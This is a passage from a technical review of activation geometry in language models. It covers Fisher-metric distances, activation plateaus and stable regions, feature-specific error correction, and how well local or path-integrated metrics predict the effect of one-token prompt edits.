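Paths must stay on the surface, and their lengths are determined by the output distribution. If the surface has 20 dimensions, TᵀHT is a 20 × 20 matrix, however many coordinates the hidden state has. Lengths computed with this matrix can still be close to zero, because H nearly vanishes wherever the model is confident. Mabrok suggests adding a small multiple of the Euclidean metric in such places, which requires choosing how much to add.

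Mabrok's two main theorems concern the limits of a finite vocabulary. One states that the share of the surface where the top two logits differ by less than ε is proportional to ε when ε is small. It assumes that decision boundaries are smooth and that the logit gap grows with distance from them at or above some minimum rate. These assumptions imply the proportionality but not the theorem's exact constant, because they set only a lower limit on the rate. The other theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared distance from a point on the surface to the nearest of N token vectors. For a k-dimensional surface, the bound shrinks as N^(−2/k), so halving it when k = 50 would take about 33 million times as many tokens. Both theorems assume that the surface exists, so neither is evidence for it.

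Mabrok measured about 1,800 hidden states per layer, taken from Wikipedia text, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each hidden state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The highest estimate in each model was between 19 and 22, although the hidden states had 768 to 2,048 coordinates. Estimates of local curvature were low. The share of predictions with a logit gap below ε was nearly proportional to ε, as the theorem predicts. But this proportionality is weak support for a manifold, because any quantity whose values are spread smoothly near zero would behave the same way. None of the measurements was a Fisher distance along a surface.

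### Dependence on the sample and the fitting method

An intrinsic dimension of about 20 makes a surface hard to fit. Halving the typical spacing between points on it would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many hidden states. Researchers can fit a curve for weekdays because they restrict the prompts to one template and already know how the answers relate. Refusal and sycophancy, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as future work, have no agreed set of values to put in order.

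Even for weekdays, the surface depends on how the researcher groups the prompts. Averaging over all the numbers a prompt might add to a day gives a single loop. When Wurgaft and colleagues separated small numbers from large ones in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they found a series of loops resembling a curved cylinder. The model's answers were less certain for larger numbers, so position along the cylinder reflected uncertainty. Two hidden states for Tuesday could share a position on the single loop but be far apart on the cylinder.

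The fitting method can affect the estimated distances as much as the data do. In a nearest-neighbour graph, one false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can greatly reduce many of the estimated distances. Modell and colleagues note that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. If the hidden states form separate clusters, there may be no path along the surface between them.

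Another disadvantage of density is that it depends on which prompts the researcher samples. If a new sample contains a hundredth as much legal text as the old one, steps between hidden states for legal text become ten times as long where β is negligible in the density formula. The model has not changed, so every perturbation would still have the same effect on its output.

Distance along the surface can also differ from the change in output. A contract and a recipe could produce hidden states that are far apart on the surface even though both make "the" almost certain as the next token. Two hidden states in a densely populated area could be close together but on opposite sides of a decision boundary between "yes" and "no". Wurgaft and colleagues found close agreement between surface distance and output change in tasks where the answers are the concept's values, so a change in the concept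 must appear in the next token. They acknowledge that more abstract concepts may affect the output in subtler ways.

### The objection to metrics at unvisited points

Supporters of surface distance object that output-based metrics rely on H and the Jacobian, which can be calculated at any vector, even though training has shaped the network's behaviour only at the hidden states it actually produces. At the middle of the weekday circle, for example, the output metric describes how the model would respond in a state that no question about weekdays produces, and the output may be unusually sensitive there. A shortest path under that metric could pass through many such states. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the incoherent outputs and side effects of straight-line steering to this kind of departure from natural hidden states.

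The reply is persuasive for long paths, especially if the aim is to learn how the model relates two concepts. It is weaker for a small step from a real hidden state, because the output metric is then computed at a point the model actually reaches. It is also weaker when someone is about to steer the model off the surface, because they need to predict the response at that unnatural point. Mabrok's metric would meet the objection while still measuring change in the output, but using it on ordinary text would first require a reliable fit to a surface of about 20 dimensions.

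## The case for stable regions with sharp boundaries

A fourth account is that a step's effect on the output depends less on its length than on whether it crosses the boundary of a stable region. This is compatible with the pullback Fisher metric, since G could be small inside a region and large at its edge. But if the edges are sharp, G at the starting point is little help in predicting the effect of a step that might reach one.

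### Why a network might suppress small changes

The argument for stable regions starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Suppose a hidden state with 768 dimensions contains 100 active features of strength 1, out of 20,000 possible features. Heimersheim and Mendel assume numbers of this order. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.036 in size, so the active features together add a random error of about √100 × 0.036, or 0.36, to the reading of each inactive feature. If later layers used these readings without correction, they would treat thousands of inactive features as partly active.

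*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the logical ANDs of pairs of features using fewer neurons than there are ANDs. Noise becomes a problem when such layers are stacked. *Circuits in Superposition 2* traces the largest error in a related construction to signals that leak from active circuits into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. A network with a single computing layer can tolerate this noise, but a deeper one needs some form of error correction.

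A threshold is the simplest way to produce a stable region with a sharp boundary. Suppose that changing a feature's reading by less than 0.5 has no effect on a layer's output. A step along one feature's direction crosses the threshold at a length of 0.5. A random step spreads its effect over all the features, so it needs a length of about 14 to change a typical reading by 0.5, although a few of the 20,000 readings would cross at a length of 3 or 4. The theory therefore predicts that hidden states from real text have an activation plateau around them, a range of perturbations with little effect, and that the plateau ends sooner in feature directions than in random ones.

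### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel tested the first prediction in GPT-2-small by applying random perturbations to the hidden state for a real ten-token passage and to a random vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states. Around the real hidden states, the KL divergence barely changed until the perturbation had rotated the state by about 40°, while around the random vectors it rose immediately. The plateaus around real hidden states are wide, since a 40° rotation at constant length moves a hidden state by 68% of its own length.

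A flat start to a KL curve is weak evidence of a plateau on its own. KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so while that quadratic holds, a step one tenth as long produces 1% of the divergence, even in a network with no plateaus. The comparison with random starting points is more informative. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by measuring Euclidean distance at the final layer, with 1,000 perturbations of each type. Before the jump, the curves rose in a roughly straight line, so small perturbations do change the final layer, but at a lower rate than during the jump. The curves were still flatter around real hidden states than around random vectors or synthetic hidden states assembled from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, even when the synthetic states imitated the angles between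 directions in a real one.

To test the second prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction from one real hidden state to another as a substitute for a feature direction. The difference between two hidden states should involve a few hundred features instead of all of them. Perturbations in these directions reached a KL divergence of 0.5 sooner than perturbations towards random vectors. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same pattern, with the steepest rise at an average distance of 20.6 towards real hidden states and 26.2 towards random vectors.

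In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in both comparisons. The direction from a hidden state h to a target t is t − h, so following it also removes part of h. They repeated the test at layer 6 on about two million tokens, using the difference between two unrelated vectors, t₁ − t₂, instead. Perturbations had less effect than before, and the gap between real and random directions almost disappeared. Removing part of h cannot fully explain the original gap, because the original directions towards random vectors also removed part of h. Even so, Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in the result on directions. The evidence for plateaus did not depend on this comparison.

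### Interpolating between prompts

Janiak and colleagues looked for boundaries between prompts by dividing the change in output at each point of an interpolation by the change at its end. A model that responded evenly would give a straight line with a slope of 1. For the prompts ending in "was very" and "was in", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. The curve was close to straight for two sentences about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". The researchers concluded that the first pair were in different regions and that the second pair probably shared one.

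They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both families, the larger models had steeper jumps. Randomly initialised OLMo models gave nearly straight lines. The jumps became steeper as training progressed, but this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. During training, two-dimensional slices through three real hidden states changed from a smooth gradient of outputs into patches with distinct borders. In some slices, existing regions also appeared to split. Models therefore learn plateaus through training, and the transformer design alone does not produce them.

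Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their evidence points at least as much to differences in the last token. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of passages with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. One low-slope pair, a passage about New York City and a biblical one about glory and multitudes, had little in common except that both ended in "and". The interpolation began after the first layer, where the hidden state at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token.

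Stable regions also differ from the linear regions, or polytopes, that earlier researchers counted in neural networks. In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines one polytope, in which the network computes an exactly linear function. Qwen2 uses smooth gates, so Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the last layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of an interpolation. Hundreds or thousands typically did, although the output curve jumped only once. A stable region therefore seems to contain many polytopes. This comparison is indirect, because nobody has measured the volume or number of the stable regions.

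### Where plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, produce the plateaus. They used pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement, so no single layer was responsible. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

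A toy model shows how weak effects can accumulate in this way. Let x be a hidden state's position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. This function leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves all other points towards the nearer end.

| Layers | Starting at 0.30 | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.55 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
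| 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 25.6 |

One layer has little effect, but after eight layers two points that started 0.1 apart are at opposite ends. The slope at the midpoint is the product of the layers' slopes, just as a network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately by holding one part's output constant at its average over the interpolation. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves only slightly, while fixing the feed-forward outputs eliminated the plateaus. The feed-forward blocks' Jacobians were also largest at the boundary, where more of their neurons switched sign per unit of distance than elsewhere. These results are illustrative and come from one model and a few prompt pairs, but they are consistent with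 each other.

### Confidence, normalisation and saturation

Giglemiani et al. and Janiak et al. both found sharp jumps in the final layer's hidden states, which are computed before the logits. Softmax therefore can't explain these jumps, although it could produce a plateau in the output probabilities on its own, because a confident prediction changes little when its logits move. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the plateau depends strongly on how many layers lie between the perturbation and the output. The number of layers would not matter if the plateau came only from converting hidden states into probabilities.

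Heimersheim and Mendel had already perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random directions disappeared. This control is less convincing because it relied on the comparison of directions that Lee and Heimersheim later criticised.

Normalisation layers offer another explanation, at least for straight-line interpolation. The straight line between two hidden states of equal length passes through shorter vectors, and a given step turns a short vector further than a long one. If the two hidden states are at right angles, the direction changes 1.27 times as fast at the midpoint as on average. One normalisation therefore produces a slight jump, but nothing close to a slope of 10. Heimersheim and Mendel also found plateaus when they kept the length constant. Shinkle and Heimersheim obtained almost the same curves from a version of GPT-2 Large without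 LayerNorm. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and received further training after other researchers removed its LayerNorm, so it may have inherited plateaus that LayerNorm helped to create.

Later layers might also saturate, meaning that many of their neurons stay off or respond at a nearly constant rate throughout a perturbation. Saturation alone would not explain why real hidden states have wider plateaus than random vectors passed through the same layers, or why untrained networks have almost no plateaus. It could still contribute if training places real hidden states where later neurons respond little.

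These controls locate the plateaus inside the network, but they do not show that superposition causes them. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theoretical work on superposition, made this objection in a comment on the 2024 report. He argued that a model that performs well must give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real hidden states whether or not it uses superposition. A random direction would have little effect simply because it is nearly at right angles to the few directions that later layers use. Heimersheim replied that this explains why stability is useful, but not how the network achieves it. Both points seem right, and a test that distinguishes the explanations needs a more specific prediction than that plateaus exist.

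### Contrastive directions

Contrastive directions are better candidates for feature directions, so they allow a more specific test. A contrastive direction is the average hidden state for one set of prompts minus the average for a matched set that differs in a single concept. Preliminary experiments in March 2026 used about thirty matched prompts for each of three contrasts: English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. The researchers rotated hidden states from ten other prompts at layer 2 of Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B and at layer 7 of Qwen 3-1.7B, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer.

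In all three models, the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions. The random directions were differences between the hidden states of unrelated prompts, so the comparison avoided the flaw in the 2024 experiments. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of about 20° towards Mandarin. Sparse autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones.

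High sensitivity does not require error correction, however, because a contrastive direction might simply lie close to a leading eigenvector of G.

### The test for feature-specific error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore compared pairs of candidate directions with mixtures of the two. They modelled the response to a perturbation v as

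R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢᵀv|^p),

where the fᵢ are feature directions of length one, the weights wᵢ measure how sensitive the model is to each, and F is a function of one number. If p is 2, the sum equals vᵀAv, with A = Σ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ. This is a quadratic form, like δhᵀG δh in the formula for KL divergence.

A quadratic form cannot make every feature stand out when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose three equally weighted features lie in a plane, along lines 60° apart. The three squared projections of any perturbation of length one add up to 1.5, so a perturbation midway between two features has the same effect as one along a feature. If the weights differ, the perpendicular eigenvectors of A, at most one per dimension, determine the response, and some mixtures of strong features have more effect than the weakest feature. Error correction requires a network that responds to individual features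 and suppresses mixtures, which is possible only if p is greater than 2.

A metric at a single point cannot reveal this. For small enough steps its prediction is always a quadratic form, so it implies p = 2 whatever happens further away. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used larger steps. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, taking medians over 30 hidden states from short web texts. They then found the angle at which each direction and each mixture reached the threshold. With the axes rescaled so that each direction alone reaches it at a distance of 1, the boundary is

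x^p + y^p = 1.

This curve is part of a circle for p = 2, and it bulges towards a square as p increases. The distance to the threshold along an equal mixture of the two directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the distance along either direction alone, with distance measured by the sine of the angle.

The table gives their results for layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The last column is calculated from the median. MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers.

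| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
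| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The contrastive set contained 33 directions for concepts, languages and programming languages, which gave 318 pairs with little overlap. Differences between random prompts are the strictest control because they are constructed in the same way as contrastive directions but have no shared concept. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. Mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and with other layers, thresholds and response measures, including KL divergence. Sparse autoencoder directions can have p above 2 without being especially sensitive, because rescaling the axes removes differences in sensitivity.

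The difference from a quadratic form is consistent but small, since an equal mixture of contrastive directions has to go only about 5% further. It may be small partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a two-layer toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on the exact values because the toy network differs so much from a language model.

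A quadratic form with a cross-term between the two directions, which the response model lacks, could also produce nearly the same result. For example, the boundary x² + y² − 0.17xy = 1 also requires an equal mixture to go about 4.6% further, and it stays within 1% of the boundary for p = 2.3. The fits are good, but their typical errors of up to 2% are too large to exclude this explanation. For unrelated directions, cross-terms should be positive as often as negative, so this explanation would require mostly negative ones for contrastive pairs. Reversing one direction in each pair would distinguish the two explanations, because it would change the sign of the cross-term but not p. The experiment did not include mixtures with a reversed direction.

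Even if the exponent p were firmly shown to be above 2, the purpose of the plateaus would remain unclear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could reflect general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that moves hidden states back to the surface where natural ones lie. In unpublished preliminary work, they searched for directions with high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A high p therefore seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

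### Barriers between natural hidden states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the boundaries without using the model's output. They rotated one natural hidden state into another at constant length, passed each intermediate vector through a few middle layers, and measured the result's speed, or how far it moved per unit of rotation. Speed was low near both natural hidden states, with a barrier of higher speed between them. Synthetic vectors with similar statistics usually shared a single low-speed basin.

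In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the probability that a random natural pair had a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair was between 0.94 and 0.996, depending on the model and type of synthetic vector. Over a single layer, the speeds around natural and synthetic vectors did not differ significantly, which fits the earlier finding that boundaries sharpen over several layers. Neither softmax nor confidence can explain these barriers, because the measurement ends well before the output.

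Low speed alone shows only that nearby vectors spread apart less than others. It does not show that the network corrects a disturbed vector by moving it back. To test for correction, Finlayson and colleagues followed synthetic vectors through later layers and compared their layer-to-layer growth in length with that of natural hidden states. The synthetic vectors' growth rate gradually approached the natural one. This suggests some correction, but two vectors can grow at the same rate and still be far apart.

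Finlayson and colleagues ran a more practical test by steering hidden states from English to Chinese. Hidden states for the two languages lay in separate basins along this direction. For each token, they chose the steering strength that moved the hidden state to the lowest-speed point of the Chinese basin. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens from 11.2% to 10.6% on English Wikipedia text and from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web text. Choosing the best strength for each token by trial would have reduced the share to 4.4% and 3.9%, so locating the basin achieved about 9% of the possible improvement on Wikipedia and 37% on the other text. The basins are relevant to what the model writes, but the point of lowest speed is often not the best place to steer to.

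This account gives no way to measure the distance between two hidden states in the same region. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar hidden states, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional surface.

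## Does a local metric predict the effect of a whole edit?

The pullback Fisher metric G estimates the KL divergence that a small step causes, using only quantities at the step's starting point. Replacing a word in a prompt is not a small step, and the model's sensitivity may change a lot between the original and the edited prompt. A researcher can instead evaluate the metric at many points along a path between the two prompts and add up the lengths of the segments, but this requires running the model at points all the way to the edited prompt.

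### From one confident prediction to another

Suppose a model with two possible tokens moves from a logit gap of 8 to a gap of −8. It starts with a probability of 0.99966 on the first token and ends with the same probability on the second.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence predicted by the metric at the start | 0.04 nats |
| True KL divergence | 7.99 nats |
| Fisher–Rao length of the path | 3.07 |
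| Half the squared length | 4.71 nats |

The prediction from the starting point is too low by a factor of nearly 190. It uses the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of 8, about 0.0003, for the whole step, but p(1 − p) rises to 0.25 at the decision boundary. The model is equally confident at the other end, so the metric there also gives 0.04 nats, and averaging the two ends does not help.

The Fisher–Rao length includes the crossing. The quarter of the step between gaps of 2 and −2 contributes 56% of the length, and six evenly spaced evaluations are enough to estimate the total as 3.03. But the length cannot exceed π. If the step continued to a gap of −20, the KL divergence would rise to 20 nats, while the length would rise only to 3.10. The length therefore reflects the reversal of the prediction but almost none of the further fall in the first token's probability.

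For small steps, half the squared length equals the KL divergence. To see why it falls short here, consider a straight step δ in the final hidden state, and let g(t) be the squared Fisher length of δ according to the metric a fraction t of the way along. Then

KL(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g(t) dt,

and the average of the KL divergences in both directions is ½∫g(t) dt. The path length is ∫√g(t) dt. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so half the squared length is at most the symmetric KL divergence, which is also 7.99 nats in this example. The shortfall is large when most of the sensitivity lies in one part of the path.

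Evaluating the metric along the whole path therefore gives the exact KL divergence of any step at the final layer. The formula is not exact for steps at earlier layers, because a straight line there generally becomes a curve at the final layer.

### How far the local prediction reaches

Picozzi compared the local prediction ½δhᵀG δh with the measured KL divergence for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models came from six families and had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The perturbations were a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, without any fitted scale.

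Picozzi chose steps small enough to count as local. In a smooth network, the local prediction is mathematically guaranteed to match the actual KL divergence for sufficiently small steps, so the result is mainly a check on the derivation and the numerical methods. It also shows that a step can be small enough for the prediction to hold and still large enough for its KL divergence to be measured. This is not guaranteed, because the KL divergence of a very small step can be too small to measure. For this reason, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the local prediction became accurate only at moderate perturbation sizes.

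The local prediction stays accurate over a shorter distance when the starting point is one where the model is confident. In the two-token case, a step from a gap of 8 towards the decision boundary can be only about 0.3 long before the prediction is off by 10%. A step that starts at the boundary can be about 1.7 long before the error is that large.

Picozzi also derives the next term of the approximation, which grows with the cube of the step's size. One part reflects how H changes as the probabilities shift, and the other how the Jacobian changes as the hidden state moves. In a test on four prompts at three layers of Pythia-410M, calculating the cubic term without the Jacobian part gave an average error of 0.345, compared with 0.018 with both parts, so changes in the later layers' response matter as well as changes in confidence. The cubic term is not enough for long steps. In the step from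 8 to −8, it raises the prediction from 0.04 to only 0.27 nats.

A local metric may still give a useful direction when its estimate of the KL divergence is poor. *FishBack* derives a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to have a small relative error. It then searches a small synthetic model for the direction that changes a concept by a given amount with the least KL divergence. The steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the radius, yet the direction calculated from G had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true best direction. However, the radius is a worst-case guarantee based on the least sensitive direction considered, so the KL estimate can still be accurate for steps far beyond it.

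Some practical edits are small enough for the local prediction to work well. Picozzi removed single sparse autoencoder features from hidden states in Pythia-410M, 303 times in total, and compared the predicted and measured KL divergences by rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The measured divergence had a correlation of 0.997 with the local prediction and 0.896 with the strength of the removed feature. The autoencoder used 32 features for each hidden state, so removing one was a fairly mild change. The high correlation for feature strength alone suggests that the removals varied widely in size, which would make them easier to rank than edits of equal length.

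### Replacing one token in a customer's message

The bank-chatbot experiment by Cavanagh and colleagues is a harder test, because each edit replaces a whole token and the edits are nearly equal in Euclidean length. The experiment used 200 messages from a set of 350 invented ones, such as "What is my current account balance". The researchers made 50 variants of each message by replacing a token with one of the 40 tokens whose embeddings were most similar to its own. They kept only variants in which the message's other tokens stayed the same.

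Cavanagh and colleagues ran the prompts through Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model, and GPT-2-small, which has no training in following instructions. The same system prompt throughout told the model to act as a helpful banking assistant and to reply in the customer's language. Each message and its variants form a family of 51 prompts, or 1,275 pairs, which gives 255,000 pairs for each model. For every pair, they calculated the symmetric KL divergence between the two distributions for the first token of the reply.

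They compared this divergence with five distances between the prompts' embeddings. Two were the Euclidean and cosine distances. The other three used the Jacobian to pull an output metric back to the embeddings, where the metric was the Euclidean distance between probability vectors, the angle between them, or the Fisher metric. They evaluated these pulled-back metrics at one prompt, averaged the lengths from both prompts, or added up lengths along the straight line between the embeddings, using six evenly spaced points. The table gives each distance's rank correlation with symmetric KL divergence within a family, averaged over the 200 families.

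| Distance | Qwen3: one end | Qwen3: both ends | Qwen3: path | GPT-2: one end | GPT-2: both ends | GPT-2: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Carried back from Euclidean | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Carried back from angle | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Carried back from Fisher | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

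The correlation depended much more on where the researchers evaluated the metric than on which output metric they chose. Integrating the Fisher metric along the path instead of evaluating it at one end raised the correlation by 0.44 on Qwen3 and 0.51 on GPT-2. The Fisher metric led the other two carried-back metrics by at most about 0.05, and the angular metric did better on GPT-2 when averaged over both ends. The comparison also favours the Fisher metric because the target is a KL divergence. The results are good evidence for including the Jacobian, but only modest evidence for the Fisher metric in particular.

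The path-integrated Fisher length did better than Euclidean distance in every family of both models. Many of the 200 messages were rewordings of the same request, so Cavanagh and colleagues count only 147 independent sources. This makes the true standard errors about 17% larger than the reported ones, too small a difference to affect the main comparisons.

Six points were not quite enough to measure the path accurately. On 40 of the Qwen3 families, using 11 points instead of six raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.87, and the linear correlation between path length and the square root of the symmetric KL divergence from 0.78 to 0.87. On three GPT-2 families, the linear correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

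### Predicting from the original prompt alone

Only the metric at the original prompt can forecast the effect of a rewording, because averaging the metric at the two prompts or integrating it along the path between them requires running the edited prompt. Cavanagh and colleagues tested this forecast on the 50 pairs in each family that consist of the original message and a variant.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
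|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.214 | 0.064 |
| Fisher, at the original prompt | 0.218 | 0.354 |
| Fisher, at the edited prompt | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| Fisher, averaged over both | 0.635 | 0.474 |
| Fisher, along the path | 0.899 | 0.940 |

On GPT-2, the forecast was useful but weak. Of the five variants it ranked as most disruptive, an average of 1.4 were among the actual top five, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. On Qwen3, the average was 0.8, and the forecast was no better than Euclidean distance.

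The metric at the edited prompt probably does better because each variant has its own matrix, calculated after the new token has changed the model's internal state. The metric at the original prompt uses a single matrix to score all 50 steps.

The metric at the original prompt is also the only version that could save computation. One ordinary run of the edited prompt gives the exact change in output, while the path length takes six runs, each with derivatives to calculate. A researcher who computed G once at the original prompt could score every one-token substitution by matrix multiplication, but on Qwen3 the scores would be hardly more informative than Euclidean distances.

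### Kinds of message and kinds of edit

Cavanagh and colleagues sorted the messages into five groups: rewordings of common requests, pairs that differ in one word, routine requests, messages that chatbots often mishandle, and adversarial messages such as "My dad forgot his password, give me access to his account". For edits to the original message, the path-integrated correlation was similar in every group, at 0.88 to 0.91 on Qwen3 and 0.93 to 0.95 on GPT-2.

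The Fisher length's advantage over Euclidean distance was largest for the adversarial and often-mishandled messages, which a bank would probably worry about most. This was because Euclidean distance did especially badly on them, not because the Fisher length did especially well. When the metric was computed at the original prompt, adversarial messages were the only group on Qwen3 with a clear gain, from 0.12 to 0.32, and that group had only 17 messages. The Fisher metric did worse than Euclidean distance on two of the other groups.

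The researchers also divided the edits into inflections (such as "work" to "works"), function-word changes (such as "in" to "on" or "my" to "your"), and all others. Function-word changes had the highest median symmetric KL divergence on both models.

| Edit | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Function word | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Other | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The path-integrated length ranked the three categories correctly on both models. The metric at the original prompt wrongly ranked function-word changes as the mildest on both, as did Euclidean distance on GPT-2. This error is much of the reason the metric predicted poorly on Qwen3.

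Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that function words are disruptive because they can change the direction of a transfer or the owner of an account. On Qwen3, at least part of the effect arises because the model's vocabulary is multilingual, and the nearest neighbours of English function words include their translations. In "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made the model reply in French and changed the first-token distribution by about 4 nats. The four most disruptive edits to this message all replaced an English function word with a French, Spanish or German one. The system prompt included an instruction to reply in the customer's language, so switching languages was reasonable. GPT-2's variants did not include such translations, and the difference between function words and other edits was smaller on that model.

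The same message is an example of the local forecast failing. Among the 50 variants, "Vous" ranked as the second most disruptive by path-integrated length, but 26th by the metric at the original prompt and 32nd by Euclidean distance. Across all the variants, the metric at the original prompt had a correlation of −0.39 with the true change, so it tended to rank the more disruptive variants lower.

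### What path integration establishes

The path-integrated correlations of 0.84 and 0.91 are weaker evidence of prediction than they seem, because the path ends at the edited prompt. Its length is the Fisher–Rao distance between the two outputs plus the length of any detour. The correlations show that detours were not large or uneven enough to change the ranking much. This tells us something about the two models, since their outputs could have taken much longer detours. But it does not show that sensitivity at one point predicts the response elsewhere, and the results from the original prompt suggest that it often does not.

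Cavanagh and colleagues accept that path integration saves no computation, but value it as evidence that the geometry is correct. Their evidence covers two small models, English messages, one-token edits and the first token of the reply. Local forecasts could work less well in larger models, where Janiak and colleagues found steeper jumps between prompts. Integrating across a steeper jump would also require more points along the path.

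### The rise in sensitivity midway

On both models, the Fisher length of a given small movement was greater in the middle of the path than at either end. Its median peaked slightly past the midpoint, at about 1.6 times the average of the two ends on Qwen3 and 4.2 times on GPT-2.

Cavanagh and colleagues attribute the rise to the artificial inputs along the path. An embedding halfway between those of "in" and "on" belongs to no token, and the model may be unusually sensitive to inputs absent from its training. But stable regions would produce the same pattern if the two prompts lay in different regions with a sharp boundary between them.

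Softmax could also contribute, as it does in the step from 8 to −8, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Cavanagh and colleagues repeated the comparison using the final hidden state, before softmax, as the output and measuring its change by Euclidean distance. On GPT-2, the rank correlation was still higher when integrating along the path (0.79) than when averaging both ends (0.39). The Jacobian must therefore vary considerably along the path.

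The existing data would allow a first test using pairs of prompts with almost identical outputs. If artificial inputs cause the rise, it should also appear between these prompts, but if boundaries cause it, it should mostly disappear. Pairs with very different outputs are less informative, because if the model is insensitive at both ends, most of the change in output has to happen in between.

A more decisive experiment would vary the two possible causes separately. This is difficult with input embeddings, because there are no real tokens between "in" and "on", but it is possible at a later layer with a concept that has intermediate values. For example, the prompts could give a person's age and ask whether they are old enough to vote where the voting age is 18. The researcher would fit a curve through the hidden states for different ages, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. Moving from age 10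 to 16 should leave the answer at "no", while moving from 15 to 21 should change it to "yes". The researcher would make each move twice, once along the curve and once in a straight line that leaves it, and measure how fast the final hidden state changes, so that softmax doesn't affect the result.

| Path | If artificial states cause the rise | If boundaries cause the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16, along the curve | No rise | No rise |
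| 10 to 16, straight line | Rise | No rise |
| 15 to 21, along the curve | No rise | Rise |
| 15 to 21, straight line | Rise | Rise |

If both causes contribute, the straight line from 10 to 16 would show the effect of leaving the curve, and the curved path from 15 to 21 would show the effect of crossing a boundary.

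## When are two perturbations of equal length comparable?

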